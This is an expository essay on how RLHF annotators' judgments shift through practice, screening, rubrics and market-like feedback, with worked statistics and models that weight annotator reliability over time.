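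Their 175 participants, in 33 groups of five or seven, traded two gambles. The long shot offered a 19% chance of £18 and the safer bet an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, after which participants made one direct choice between the two gambles. This let the researchers look for preference reversal, in which a person puts a higher price on the long shot but chooses the safer bet, or the other way round.

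| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between selling and buying price, long shot | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Gap between selling and buying price, safer bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| People who priced the long shot higher but chose the safer bet (selling prices) | 49 | 42 |
| People with the opposite reversal (selling prices) | 10 | 19 |
| People who priced the long shot higher but chose the safer bet (buying prices) | 39 | 41 |
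| People with the opposite reversal (buying prices) | 10 | 12 |

The gap between selling and buying prices almost disappeared, which shaping can't explain. Preference reversal persisted, with about a third of the participants contradicting themselves on selling prices in round 1 and about a third in round 6.

Loomes and colleagues suggest that a market corrects only the errors that make a trader lose out. Someone who asks too much in the hope of a bargain misses a sale they would have welcomed, and next time asks for less. Someone who overvalues a long shot because they focus on the £18 prize can't learn from the market price that they have weighed the prize too heavily. Even an error that people could recognise may do them no harm. A buyer who values a gamble at £5 but bids £7 will be content if the price turns out to be £4. Experience therefore removed a misunderstanding about how to trade,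 but it did not reveal a preference that stayed the same whether people named prices or chose directly. If annotators are similar, months of practice needn't make their scores for single answers agree with their comparisons of pairs.

Tufano tested the two accounts against each other more directly. He needed a good with no familiar price and no resale value, so he paid 200 students to drink equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet fizzy drink. Everyone tasted 30 ml first. In each of six periods they then stated the payment they would require to drink another 60 ml, and the median request in each group of five or seven became the price. Anyone who had asked for less than the price drank at once and received the money at the end.

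Tufano assigned the students to 32 markets at random. If each student had a fixed dislike of the drink and was gradually discovering it, the average bid should have stayed about the same across markets. If the students were instead adjusting their bids towards the market price, the average should have moved towards a different value in each market.

| | Prediction if people discover | Prediction if prices shape | Result |
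|---|---|---|---|
| Average bids in period 1 | Same in all markets | Same in all markets | No significant difference |
| Average bids in period 6 | Same in all markets | May differ | Large differences (p < 0.001) |
| Variation within markets | May rise or fall | Falls | Fell by 53% |
| Variation between markets | Doesn't rise | May rise | Tripled |

Across all markets, the students' bids varied only about 10% less at the end than at the start, but the share of that variation explained by which market a student was in rose from 17% in period 1 to 57% in period 6. Bids had become more alike within markets, while the differences between markets had grown. Someone watching a single market would have seen bids converge and might well have concluded that its members were finding the drink's true cost to them.

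Tufano also fitted a simple rule for how each bid changed from one period to the next:

b_t = b_{t−1} + θ(p_{t−1} − b_{t−1})

Here b is a person's bid, p is the price and θ is the fraction of the gap between them that the person closes. He estimated θ at 0.77, so a student who had asked for £1.50 when the price was £1.00 would next ask for about £1.12, ignoring a small constant in the fitted equation. This estimate is weaker evidence than the split between markets, which random variation in bids would not produce. If bids merely varied randomly around a fixed personal value, an unusually high bid would still tend to be followed by a lower one, and the fitted equation would wrongly attribute the fall to the price.

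The result is especially hard to explain under the discovered preference hypothesis because the experiment met most of Plott's conditions. The students practised, had money at stake and tasted the drink beforehand, and those who traded drank more of it straight away. But the experiment doesn't show that the price changed how bad the drink tasted to them. Students may have come to see the price as the going rate and asked for that amount, while disliking the mixture as much as before. Someone learning only from the bids couldn't tell these two possibilities apart.

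Other experiments have found less shaping. Tufano cites one that detected no significant pull towards earlier prices. Loomes and colleagues cite auctions of sandwiches with varying risks of contamination, where the pull was small and disappeared when participants had more information about the sandwiches. That would make sense if people rely on outside cues mainly when they have little other information. If so, the preferences of annotators who understand the material well may be harder to shape than those of annotators who understand neither answer.

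### Orderly choices around an arbitrary starting point

A person's choices can be consistent with one another and still depend on something arbitrary. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this pattern coherent arbitrariness in 2003. For example, an experimenter might offer two people money to listen to an unpleasant noise. The first has just considered an offer of 10 cents and asks for 20 cents for a short noise and 40 cents for a long one. The second has just considered an offer of a dollar and asks for 80 cents and $1.60. Both sensibly want twice as much for the longer noise, but how much they ask for overall depends on the earlier offer, an amount that has nothing to do with the noise.

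According to Loomes and colleagues, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that such arbitrary cues continued to affect people's valuations in repeated markets. Tufano tried to reproduce the starting effect by first asking students whether they would drink the mixture for 5p, 25p or £1.25, but the question made no significant difference to their bids. He suspects this was because he asked students to accept or reject each price on a list, whereas participants in the earlier experiment named their own figure.

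If only the level of reward is arbitrary, annotators' comparisons are unaffected, because they depend only on differences in reward. They would be distorted if chance influenced how annotators trade one quality off against another. An annotator whose first dozen pairs happen to include several cruel replies might decide that kindness matters more than candour, then apply that view so consistently for months that their comparisons would pass any check for coherence. Nobody appears to have tested whether annotators' opening pairs have this effect, though a designer could do so by randomly assigning annotators different opening sets and comparing their later work.

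### What growing consistency shows

Consistency is easy to measure and tempting to read as a sign of discovery. An annotator who chooses the frank answer with the same probability p each time gives the same answer twice with a probability of

p² + (1 − p)²

For the annotator who went from 70% frank answers to 30%, this gives a consistency of 58% in both halves, so the reversal would not show up. If the later share had been 10%, consistency would have risen to 82% even though the annotator's preference had reversed.

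Growing consistency does show that something systematic has come to govern the choices. It may be a preference that the annotator has worked out by facing hard trade-offs, as Hoeffler and Ariely believe. It may equally be a standard picked up from the group, or a shortcut such as always choosing the shorter answer. Hoeffler and Ariely themselves distinguish the settling of a taste from its acquisition. Many people start with sweet, light beers and end up preferring bitter ones, and by then they have changed what they want from a beer instead of merely becoming surer of it. Consistency could rise in both cases. Only in the first would the later choices be a clearer version of the earlier ones. (Statistical methods can sometimes separate falling noise from changing taste, but they need more than a consistency score.)

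In emails from 2015 that Sugden has published, Kahneman proposed letting people judge for themselves which of two conflicting choices is more their own. In one of his examples, people are asked whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. Kahneman recalled that people who answered the lost-ticket question first often said no, then said yes to the lost-cash question, while people who answered in the opposite order said yes to both. He inferred that people regarded their answer about the cash as truer to themselves.

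This was an informal observation, and Kahneman conceded that some conflicts leave people "dumbfounded", with no sense that either answer is the real one. Sugden doubts that people have stable views about their true selves. But Kahneman's test favors the answer people stand by, regardless of when they gave it. The later answer was yes in both sequences, but people asked the cash question first had also said yes at the start, so discounting their first answer would have discarded one they endorsed.

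### Annotators rarely live with the answers they choose

Of Plott's conditions, annotators usually have plenty of practice but little outcome feedback. Loomes and colleagues repeated their auctions but not the direct choice between gambles, reasoning that participants get no new information from recording which gamble they prefer when no consumption follows. Most annotation is similar, since the annotator picks one of two answers and then sees the next pair.

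How much this matters depends on the quality being judged. Annotators consume an answer by reading it, so they can find out whether they enjoy a dry tone or tire of long introductions, but not whether medical advice was sound or a business plan worked. For some tasks, a designer could supply the missing experience, for instance by having annotators follow the repair instructions they preferred and then compare again. When the choice is between frank and soothing replies to a novelist, the novelist, rather than the annotator, learns which was better, perhaps a year later. Delaney and colleagues expect preferences to be hardest to discover when even the consumer can't assess the value of what they chose, as with donations to charity. Judgments about honesty or long-term harm probably belong in that group.

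Choices can drift in one direction even without feedback. Loomes and colleagues cite several studies in which people worked through long series of paired gambles, some of them repeated, and grew more cautious although nobody told them that caution was correct. They may have been discovering that they disliked risk, or they may have been getting tired and choosing whatever seemed safe. Annotation is similar enough that annotators' judgments could plausibly drift too, though the direction is unknown.

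Incentives differ too. Tufano's students had to drink what they had agreed to drink, so they could regret a careless bid. An annotator's pay may depend on whether the designer accepts the work, but it seldom depends on whether the annotator would have been glad to receive the chosen answer. When annotators do get feedback, it often comes from gold items. This feedback is more like the price on Tufano's blackboard than the taste of the drink, because annotators learn from it what someone else has decided.

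## How training, rubrics and screening move later judgments toward the designer

Besides gold items, designers use selection tests, written rubrics, worked examples, replies to annotators' questions and feedback on disagreements to bring annotators' answers closer to their own. They can also remove people from the pool. Some of these tools work by conversion, meaning that an individual annotator comes to answer more like the designer. Others work by selection, meaning that people who disagree with the designer never join or don't stay, though no individual's answers change. Both make later comparisons agree with the designer more often than earlier ones.

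### From applicant to trained annotator

The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a family of language models that Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI, describes most of these steps. Before anyone produced training data, the researchers screened candidates for the labelling work. They labelled a set of prompts and outputs themselves, gave candidates the same kind of task and measured how often the candidates' judgments matched their own. In one test, candidates identified sensitive texts, meaning those likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and in another they ranked outputs by overall quality. The researchers also marked candidates' written answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for 75% agreement on both labelling tests and a mark of 6 for the written answers, but they treated these cutoffs as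 soft and made the final choice subjectively.

For questions of taste, 75% is a high cutoff for agreement. In an earlier project on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If ranking InstructGPT's outputs was about as difficult, a candidate at the cutoff matched a researcher's labels about as well as a second researcher would have. "The designer's standard" was probably also less uniform than that phrase suggests.

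The people who passed went through onboarding and received detailed instructions for each task. The instructions for the final evaluations define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps with their task. Examples include writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and remembering that "football" doesn't always mean American football. Few people would object to these, but each directs annotators' attention to something they might otherwise have ignored.

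Worked examples show annotators how the designer applies a rubric's general rules. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers gave the annotation company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. An annotator who studies these comparisons may pick up preferences that the instructions never mention, such as a liking for shorter answers.

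Annotators still run into cases that neither the rules nor the examples settle. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One answer might be the most accurate, another might refer the person to a doctor, and a third might reassure them. A rubric that lists all three aims without ranking them leaves the choice to the annotator. Buyl and colleagues analysed two datasets of safety comparisons and found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

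Designers can narrow labelers' discretion by answering questions as they come up. OpenAI's researchers did this in a chat room they shared with the contractors. An answer given there can settle similar cases for everyone who reads it. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recommends such immediate guidance because it can "further regulate the annotation of labelers".

Gold items then check whether annotators apply the designer's standard. They also teach that standard if annotators learn the expected answer after a mistake. Feedback on disagreements between annotators has much the same effect when the designer decides who was right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, regards testing annotators against the designer's own labels as a clear sign that their job is to extend the designer's judgment to new cases.

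Annotators with low scores can also be dropped. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, lists two standard criteria for screening annotators: agreement with one another and agreement with experts. The second keeps only those who often agree with the experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* describes a milder form of screening, in which researchers select a group of high-agreement annotators as "super raters".

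### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by extension to OpenAI's, because they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions. They also name other influences, including the contractors' own preferences and the prompts OpenAI's customers sent. They don't claim that researchers, contractors or customers are the right people to consult, and they call for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the finished model.

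One of their examples suggests how instructions to annotators can affect a model's answers. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told annotators to reward epistemic humility. If so, annotators helped to produce an unintended fault by following the rubric well. The researchers didn't train a second model without that instruction, so their explanation remains a guess.

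The effect of the screening test is harder to see. The researchers hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers without testing them. These annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors, so the test did not produce a more uniform group. But the test selected for agreement with the researchers, which these figures don't measure, so the two groups could still have leaned different ways.

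Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their models had learned preferences specific to the screened contractors. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the contractors did. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out of training, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. These results are good evidence that people broadly agreed about which model was better, but weaker evidence that they agreed on narrower questions, such as whether to be frank or soothing, because a difference on a small share of prompts would barely change the averages.

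### How a pool can change when its members don't

Screening alone can raise annotators' average agreement with the designer, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 annotators judge contested items, on which sensible people may disagree with the designer. Half of them agree with the designer on 90% of these items and half on 60%, so the average agreement is 75%. If the designer then drops everyone whose agreement is below 75%, the average rises to 90%.

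Real tests are less exact, and their errors make selection look even more like learning. If the designer tests each annotator on 20 contested gold items and requires 15 matching answers, about 99% of the first group pass. So do about 13% of the second group, by luck. Repeating the test each month with new items gives these expected results:

| | Annotators left | Average agreement with the designer |
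|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 75% |
| After the first test | 56 | 87% |
| After the second test | 50 | 90% |
| After the third test | 48 | 90% |

Agreement rises quickly and then levels off, as it would if the annotators were learning. The change also affects the reward model. If all the contested items pit frank answers against soothing ones and the designer prefers the soothing answers, then with β = 1 the fitted reward difference in favour of soothing answers doubles, from ln 3 = 1.10 to ln 9 = 2.20. Selection can also reverse a majority. If the two groups agreed with the designer on 80% and 10% of the items, the original pool would side with the designer 45% of the time and the remaining annotators 80% of the time.

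A designer who keeps annotators' identities can separate the two effects. The total change in average agreement is

(stayers later − stayers at the start) + (stayers at the start − everyone at the start)

The first bracket measures how much the people who stayed changed, from training or any other cause, and the second measures selection. If everyone began at 75% agreement on average, and the people who stayed began at 90% and ended at 93%, selection accounts for 15 of the 18 points. The designer should measure the starting agreement of those who stayed on items other than the ones used to drop people. People who passed by luck scored higher on the test than they normally would, so using their test scores would overstate selection and understate conversion.

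Selection can occur even if the designer dismisses no one. Annotators who dislike a rubric may quit, as many of Hata and colleagues' workers did under the strict threshold, and the designer may never learn why.

Selection also changes the effect of weighting comparisons by date. In the example with the exact cut, suppose the project runs for ten months, each working annotator makes 100 comparisons a month, and the cut comes at the end of the first month. The 50 dissenters contribute 5,000 comparisons and the others 50,000, so with equal weights the dissenters have 9% of the influence, though they were half of the original annotators. Dropping the first month as a training period removes their views completely. Giving every first-month comparison ten times the normal weight raises their share only to about a third, because the people who stayed were working that month too. It also amplifies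 any beginners' mistakes. To give the two groups equal influence, the designer would have to apply the tenfold weight only to the dissenters' comparisons.

Candidates who fail a screening test before hiring contribute no comparisons, so no weighting can restore their views. Selection may therefore shape even an annotator's first comparisons. The earliest comparisons from InstructGPT's screened contractors came from people the researchers had chosen partly for agreeing with them.

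### Asking for a personal view or a shared standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own beliefs, as a survey would, so that the designer can learn how much they disagree. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief, spelled out in the guidelines, so that they agree. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive data, while a social media company needs prescriptive data to train a model that enforces its policy.

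Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but the groups received different instructions.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether the annotator personally feels the post is hateful | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
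| Prescriptive | Same as the control group | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if people assigned labels at random, using each label as often as the group did overall. For the descriptive group, an agreement of 73.9% and a kappa of 0.20 imply that P_e was about 67%. Most of that group's agreement could therefore have arisen by chance, because one label was much more common than the other.

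The detailed guidelines made a very large difference, and selection is an unlikely explanation because the researchers assigned people at random. But the experiment doesn't show that the guidelines changed anyone's beliefs. Someone in the prescriptive group could apply the criteria faithfully, then give the opposite answer when asked for their own view of the same post. Röttger and colleagues describe the result as people applying a specified belief instead of their own.

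Members of the control group had a definition and a question about criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than people who were simply saying how they felt, and they disagreed about much the same posts. With little guidance, annotators apparently fall back on their own views even when the designer asks for something else. If a project starts with a short rubric and later replaces it with a long one, its early comparisons may be descriptive in practice and its later ones prescriptive. Agreement would jump when the rubric changed, and anyone who saw only the labels might attribute the jump to the annotators' growing experience.

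*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to data for aligning language models. It classes OpenAI's WebGPT, a model for information-seeking dialogue, as prescriptive because its developers gave contractors a video and detailed instructions to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible. It classes Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants as descriptive because the researchers mostly let crowd workers decide what those words meant. Rising agreement with the developers would have been a sign of success for WebGPT, but in Anthropic's project it could have meant that the developers' views were influencing data intended to record other people's views.

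Some projects do not clearly choose between surveying a range of beliefs and applying one belief consistently. Kirk and colleagues point out that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls the evaluation of a summary subjective, then on the same page discusses differences between annotators as noise that more labels might average out. In a project on harmful outputs, Anthropic's researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined but still reported how often annotators agreed with them. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets collected without a clear choice serve neither purpose properly.

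### Training people to follow a chosen rule

The delivery-game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a closer view of conversion because the researchers knew which rule they were teaching. Participants guided a vehicle around a grid, losing points for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gaining one point for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short routes, usually three moves long. The two rules for judging routes, points collected so far and closeness to the best possible play, can favor different routes. For example, a route that stops to pick up a coin may be ahead on points but further from the destination.

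The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. In the first experiment, they displayed the relevant numbers beside each route without telling participants to use them. In the second, they taught participants to calculate the numbers, showed them a detailed example and gave them feedback on practice comparisons. They also warned participants against specific ways of judging, such as choosing a route because it looked promising for later. In the third, they changed only the question, asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making" instead of which one people preferred. In a follow-up to the second experiment, they taught participants the rule in the delivery game and then asked for comparisons in a new game with a spaceship and different point values.

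The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | People per group | Points so far | Best possible play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

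All the increases in the table are statistically significant, but the two small decreases are not. Training in the points rule carried over to the new game, but training in the best-play rule didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people trained in the best-play rule were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. They reported more difficulty concentrating than people trained in the points rule (2.4 against 1.2 on a 1-to-7 scale). People without training already followed the best-play rule fairly often, which also left less room for improvement.

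Rewording the question had less predictable effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers worded a question to make people think about expected results, but it moved their answers significantly towards the rule about good decisions. A designer who rewrites a rubric halfway through a project may likewise shift judgments without meaning to, or shift them in a different way than intended.

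The samples are small, and the main tests treat each pair of routes as a separate observation, even though each person in the training and rewording experiments judged 50 pairs. The tests therefore probably overstate how certain the results are. In the first training experiment, the researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, and recruited replacements. They excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the groups that learned the points rule and no rule, but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the best-play rule. Because the first two groups had equal exclusions, selection is unlikely to explain the large effect on the points rule. The comparison for the best-play rule is less secure because the exclusion rates differed.

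Getting people to follow a rule more closely didn't always improve the learned reward function either. In the first training experiment, comparisons from people trained in the points rule produced worse reward functions than those from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards under that rule. In the new game, training improved the learned rewards for both rules, even though it hadn't measurably moved people towards the best-play rule.

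Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express their preferences, not their underlying values. The design can't establish that they succeeded in any sense that would apply to annotators. The researchers assigned the values by telling participants what coins and sheep were worth. Those point values stayed fixed, but nobody measured what the participants themselves cared about before and after. The trained groups were also asked which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, while the untrained group was asked which path they preferred. A correct answer about scores doesn't show whether a person's preferences changed. The study was also short (the fee implies about half an hour of work), so it can't rule out that months of the same treatment would change what people value.

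The surveys at the end offer some support for the idea that people can follow a rule without adopting it. Participants in the first training experiment rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 for the points rule and 6.3 for the best-play rule, even though training had moved choices much further towards the points rule. The contrast was sharper in the new game. People who had learned the points rule rated their agreement at 4.8 and followed it 86% of the time, while those who had learned the best-play rule rated their agreement at 6.6 but followed it no more often than untrained people. How closely an annotator follows a rubric is therefore a poor guide to whether they believe in it.

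### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

Annotators may also change their answers without instruction because they know what the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two papers by Treiman, Ho and Kool, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) and *Do people think fast or slow when training AI?* (2025). They summarise the papers as finding that people often adjust their judgments when they believe a learning system will use them, and that some override their own judgment to teach the system a norm.

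Such a change doesn't necessarily bring the annotator closer to the designer. An annotator who would welcome a harsh verdict on their own novel might choose the soothing answer because they think a chatbot that talks to strangers should be gentle. Both judgments are the annotator's own, but one is about what they would like to receive and the other is about how an AI should behave. If the annotator doesn't learn how the designer will use the comparisons until the second month, the shift could look like an effect of the rubric or of practice. Explaining the purpose before the first comparison would remove this source of drift, but the designer still wouldn't know which judgment the early data contain.

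### Errors that a rubric can teach people to see

Designers can reasonably argue that rubric training helps annotators notice errors rather than merely replacing their views with the designers' own. People who compare two answers quickly may miss an invented reference, a broken constraint or a wrong dose, and a rubric can teach them to look for these things. An annotator who then rejects an answer they would previously have accepted has noticed an error, not given up a conviction, and most would probably call their earlier choice a mistake.

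Instructions can also correct some biases. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Maarten Sap and others, who found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In a 2019 study by Sap and others, instructions aimed at the problem reduced racial bias in the labels but didn't eliminate it. Giving more weight to the annotators' first, uninstructed judgments would bring some of that bias back.

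Röttger and colleagues also argue that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so others can examine and challenge it. When annotators disagree, the designer has a reason to find out whether someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Written guidelines are easier to challenge than unspoken standards, but only if people outside the project can read them. Röttger and colleagues note that it took a whistleblower to share the 300 pages of rules that Facebook's moderators used. Worked examples, gold items and answers in a private chat room are usually even harder for outsiders to inspect, although they may shape judgments just as much.

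Annotators may agree more with the designer because they have learned to see errors or because they have only learned to reproduce the designer's taste, so better agreement can't show which happened. A fairer test would have them look for mistakes that independent experts had planted in the outputs, so that success didn't depend on the designer's opinion. Asking the trained annotators to evaluate the finished model isn't enough. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to judge a model with the same workforce that trained it, because a good result shows only that the model fits those people's judgments, which may not capture what matters.

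Most rubrics probably both correct annotators' mistakes and replace some of their views with the designer's. For example, an annotator might disagree with the designer on 40 of 100 contested items before training and on 10 afterwards. If 20 of the 30 changed answers involve factual errors the annotator had overlooked and the other 10 involve tone, keeping only the later answers would fix the 20 mistakes but lose the annotator's own views on tone. Restoring the early answers would recover those views but also bring back the mistakes.

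The designer can avoid part of this trade-off by collecting separate judgments of accuracy and tone and weighting each on its own schedule. In addition to an overall score, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors already recorded whether an output made up facts, broke a constraint in the prompt or gave harmful advice.

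## Models and rules that weight judgments by time

A designer who wants to weight early and later judgments differently can estimate how reliable each annotator was at each stage and derive the weights from those estimates, or fix the weights by date, for example by dropping everyone's first hundred comparisons. Estimated weights depend on who supplied the reference answers, because reliability is the probability of matching those answers. They can still look more objective than fixed weights because they come from data.

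### One reliability score per annotator

The models that track changes in annotators' reliability build on a simpler one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which treats each annotator's reliability as fixed. Their method estimates both the right answers and each annotator's error rates when neither is known at the start. It begins with a rough guess, then alternates between using the current answers to estimate the error rates and using those rates to work out the most probable answers, until the results stop changing.

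*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to comparisons of language models' answers, in which annotators could favour either answer or call a tie. For each annotator, the method estimates a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of casting each vote given each possible correct verdict. Each round first calculates the probability that each verdict is correct from everyone's votes and the current matrices. It then re-estimates the matrices by counting each annotator's votes, weighting each count by those probabilities.

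The calculation is easiest to follow without ties. Suppose that annotator j is right with probability p_j whichever answer is better, that annotators make their errors independently, and that both answers are equally likely to be better beforehand. Let v_j be +1 for a vote for answer A and −1 for a vote for answer B. Then

ln(P(A is better)/P(B is better)) = Σ v_j ln(p_j/(1 − p_j))

The best weight for a vote is therefore the log-odds of the annotator being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who guesses gets 0. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If votes for A count as positive and votes for B as negative, the weighted sum is −1.39. B therefore has an 80% probability of being better, even though A got more votes.

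Huang and colleagues used two datasets. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers judged by 227 annotators, whose reliability scores averaged 0.646. An annotator who always voted for a tie would have scored one third. Most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8, and those below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 pairs but doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers grouped judgments by their position in each record and treated the six positions as six annotators. If different people filled the same position, its score doesn't measure any one person's reliability and can't be used to track a person over time.

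The researchers then trained language models on the inferred answers, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. With MultiPref and a standard training method, a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Inferring the answers also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. The researchers left ties out of training, so some of Llama's gain may have come from avoiding contested pairs. Removing only the pairs that annotators had felt least sure about raised Llama's win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain.

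Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has an unobserved true preference. They describe it as a statistical device for combining votes, not as a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but their calculation still treats every vote that differs from it as an error. If a minority of annotators consistently prefer frank answers and the majority prefer soothing ones, the minority will receive low reliability scores however carefully they judge.

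### Letting reliability change

A fixed score also hides learning and fatigue. An annotator who is right 60% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second gets a score of about 75%, which gives every vote a weight of 1.10. The early votes then get almost three times the weight they should, and the later votes get half the weight they should.

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, allowed reliability to change from one judgment to the next. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, summarise the underlying model as a random walk:

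x_t = x_(t−1) + ε_t

Here x_t is the annotator's skill at judgment t, and ε_t is a random step up or down. To estimate accuracy, Donmez and colleagues developed a variant of the particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a set of weighted guesses and updates them after every judgment.

For example, suppose the algorithm starts with three equally likely guesses for an annotator's accuracy, 50%, 70% and 90%, which average 70%. If the next judgment is right, the algorithm weights the guesses in the ratio 5 to 7 to 9, because a right answer is more likely under the higher guesses, and the average rises to 74%. If the judgment is wrong, the ratio is 5 to 3 to 1 and the average falls to 61%. The algorithm then moves each guess by a small random amount before the next judgment, so the estimate can still change after a long run of similar results.

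Donmez and colleagues used the estimates to decide which annotators to ask next. Their method predicted the true answers significantly better than asking everyone and taking the majority vote, and it tracked annotators' accuracy well without gold items. But as Jung and colleagues point out, the evidence came entirely from simulations.

Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, combined a random walk with confusion matrices. Their method represents the evidence about an annotator as counts. The static version of the model adds 1 to one of the counts after each judgment, so if an annotator has eight right answers and two wrong ones, another error lowers their estimated reliability from 80% to 73%.

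The dynamic version first shrinks both counts, because the annotator may have changed since those judgments. It converts counts a and b into log-odds of ln(a/b), with a variance of about 1/a + 1/b, adds the variance of the random step, and converts the result back. With a step variance of 0.5, counts of 8 and 2 become 4.4 and 1.1. The ten past judgments now count as about five and a half, and one more error lowers the estimate to 68%. This procedure discounts old evidence about the annotator but not the annotator's old votes, so a vote from the first week can keep a large weight if the annotator was reliable that week.

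The method goes through the record forward and then backward, so later judgments also inform the estimates for earlier ones. For example, if judgments 2 to 30 are nearly all correct, the backward pass raises the estimate for judgment 1, about which the forward pass had little evidence. A designer checking work as it arrives can use only the forward estimates, but one fitting a reward model at the end of a project can use both.

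Simpson and colleagues combined the votes of volunteers who judged whether objects in telescope images were supernovae. The static version of their model far outperformed other established ways of combining the votes, and the researchers used the dynamic version to study how individual volunteers changed. Supernovae are a convenient subject for such a model because whether one occurred doesn't depend on what the volunteers think.

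### An annotator who improves

A random walk has no direction, so it can follow an annotator's improvement but not predict it. Jung and colleagues added two parameters:

x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + ε_t

P(correct at t) = 1/(1 + exp(−x_t))

The parameter φ determines how much of the previous value carries over, and c adds a constant at every step. With c = 0 and φ = 1, the formula becomes a random walk again. If φ lies between −1 and 1, x_t settles around c/(1 − φ).

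One of the paper's examples is Bob, who gets most of his first tasks wrong and most of his later ones right. His parameters are c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, and he starts at x_0 = −1. Without the random steps, the formula gives these values:

| Task | x_t | Probability that Bob is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 31% |
| 2 | −0.62 | 35% |
| 3 | −0.458 | 39% |
| 6 | −0.06 | 48% |
| 7 | +0.04 | 51% |
| 20 | +0.76 | 68% |
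| 50 | +0.99 | 73% |

The paper gives −0.5, −0.35 and −0.215 for the first three tasks, but the first value should be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the other two were calculated from the wrong value. In the long run x_t approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73%.

The formula assumes that annotators approach a stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly, but not that practice helps. An annotator with the same c and φ who started at x_0 = 3 would decline from 95% accuracy to the same 73%. An annotator who performs well, lapses for twenty pictures and then recovers fits this pattern badly, because the model can represent the lapse only as a run of unlucky random steps.

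Since x_t is the log-odds of Bob being right, it is the best weight for his vote. His first vote has a weight of −0.8, so it counts against the answer he chose. If he prefers A and there is no other evidence, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 that B is better. His votes count in favour of his choices only from the seventh task onward.

A negative weight makes sense only if a beginner's errors are systematic, so that he is wrong more often than if he guessed. A designer who estimates Bob's early accuracy from a few gold items could easily mistake guessing for systematic error, because someone who guesses on ten items gets three or fewer right about 17% of the time.

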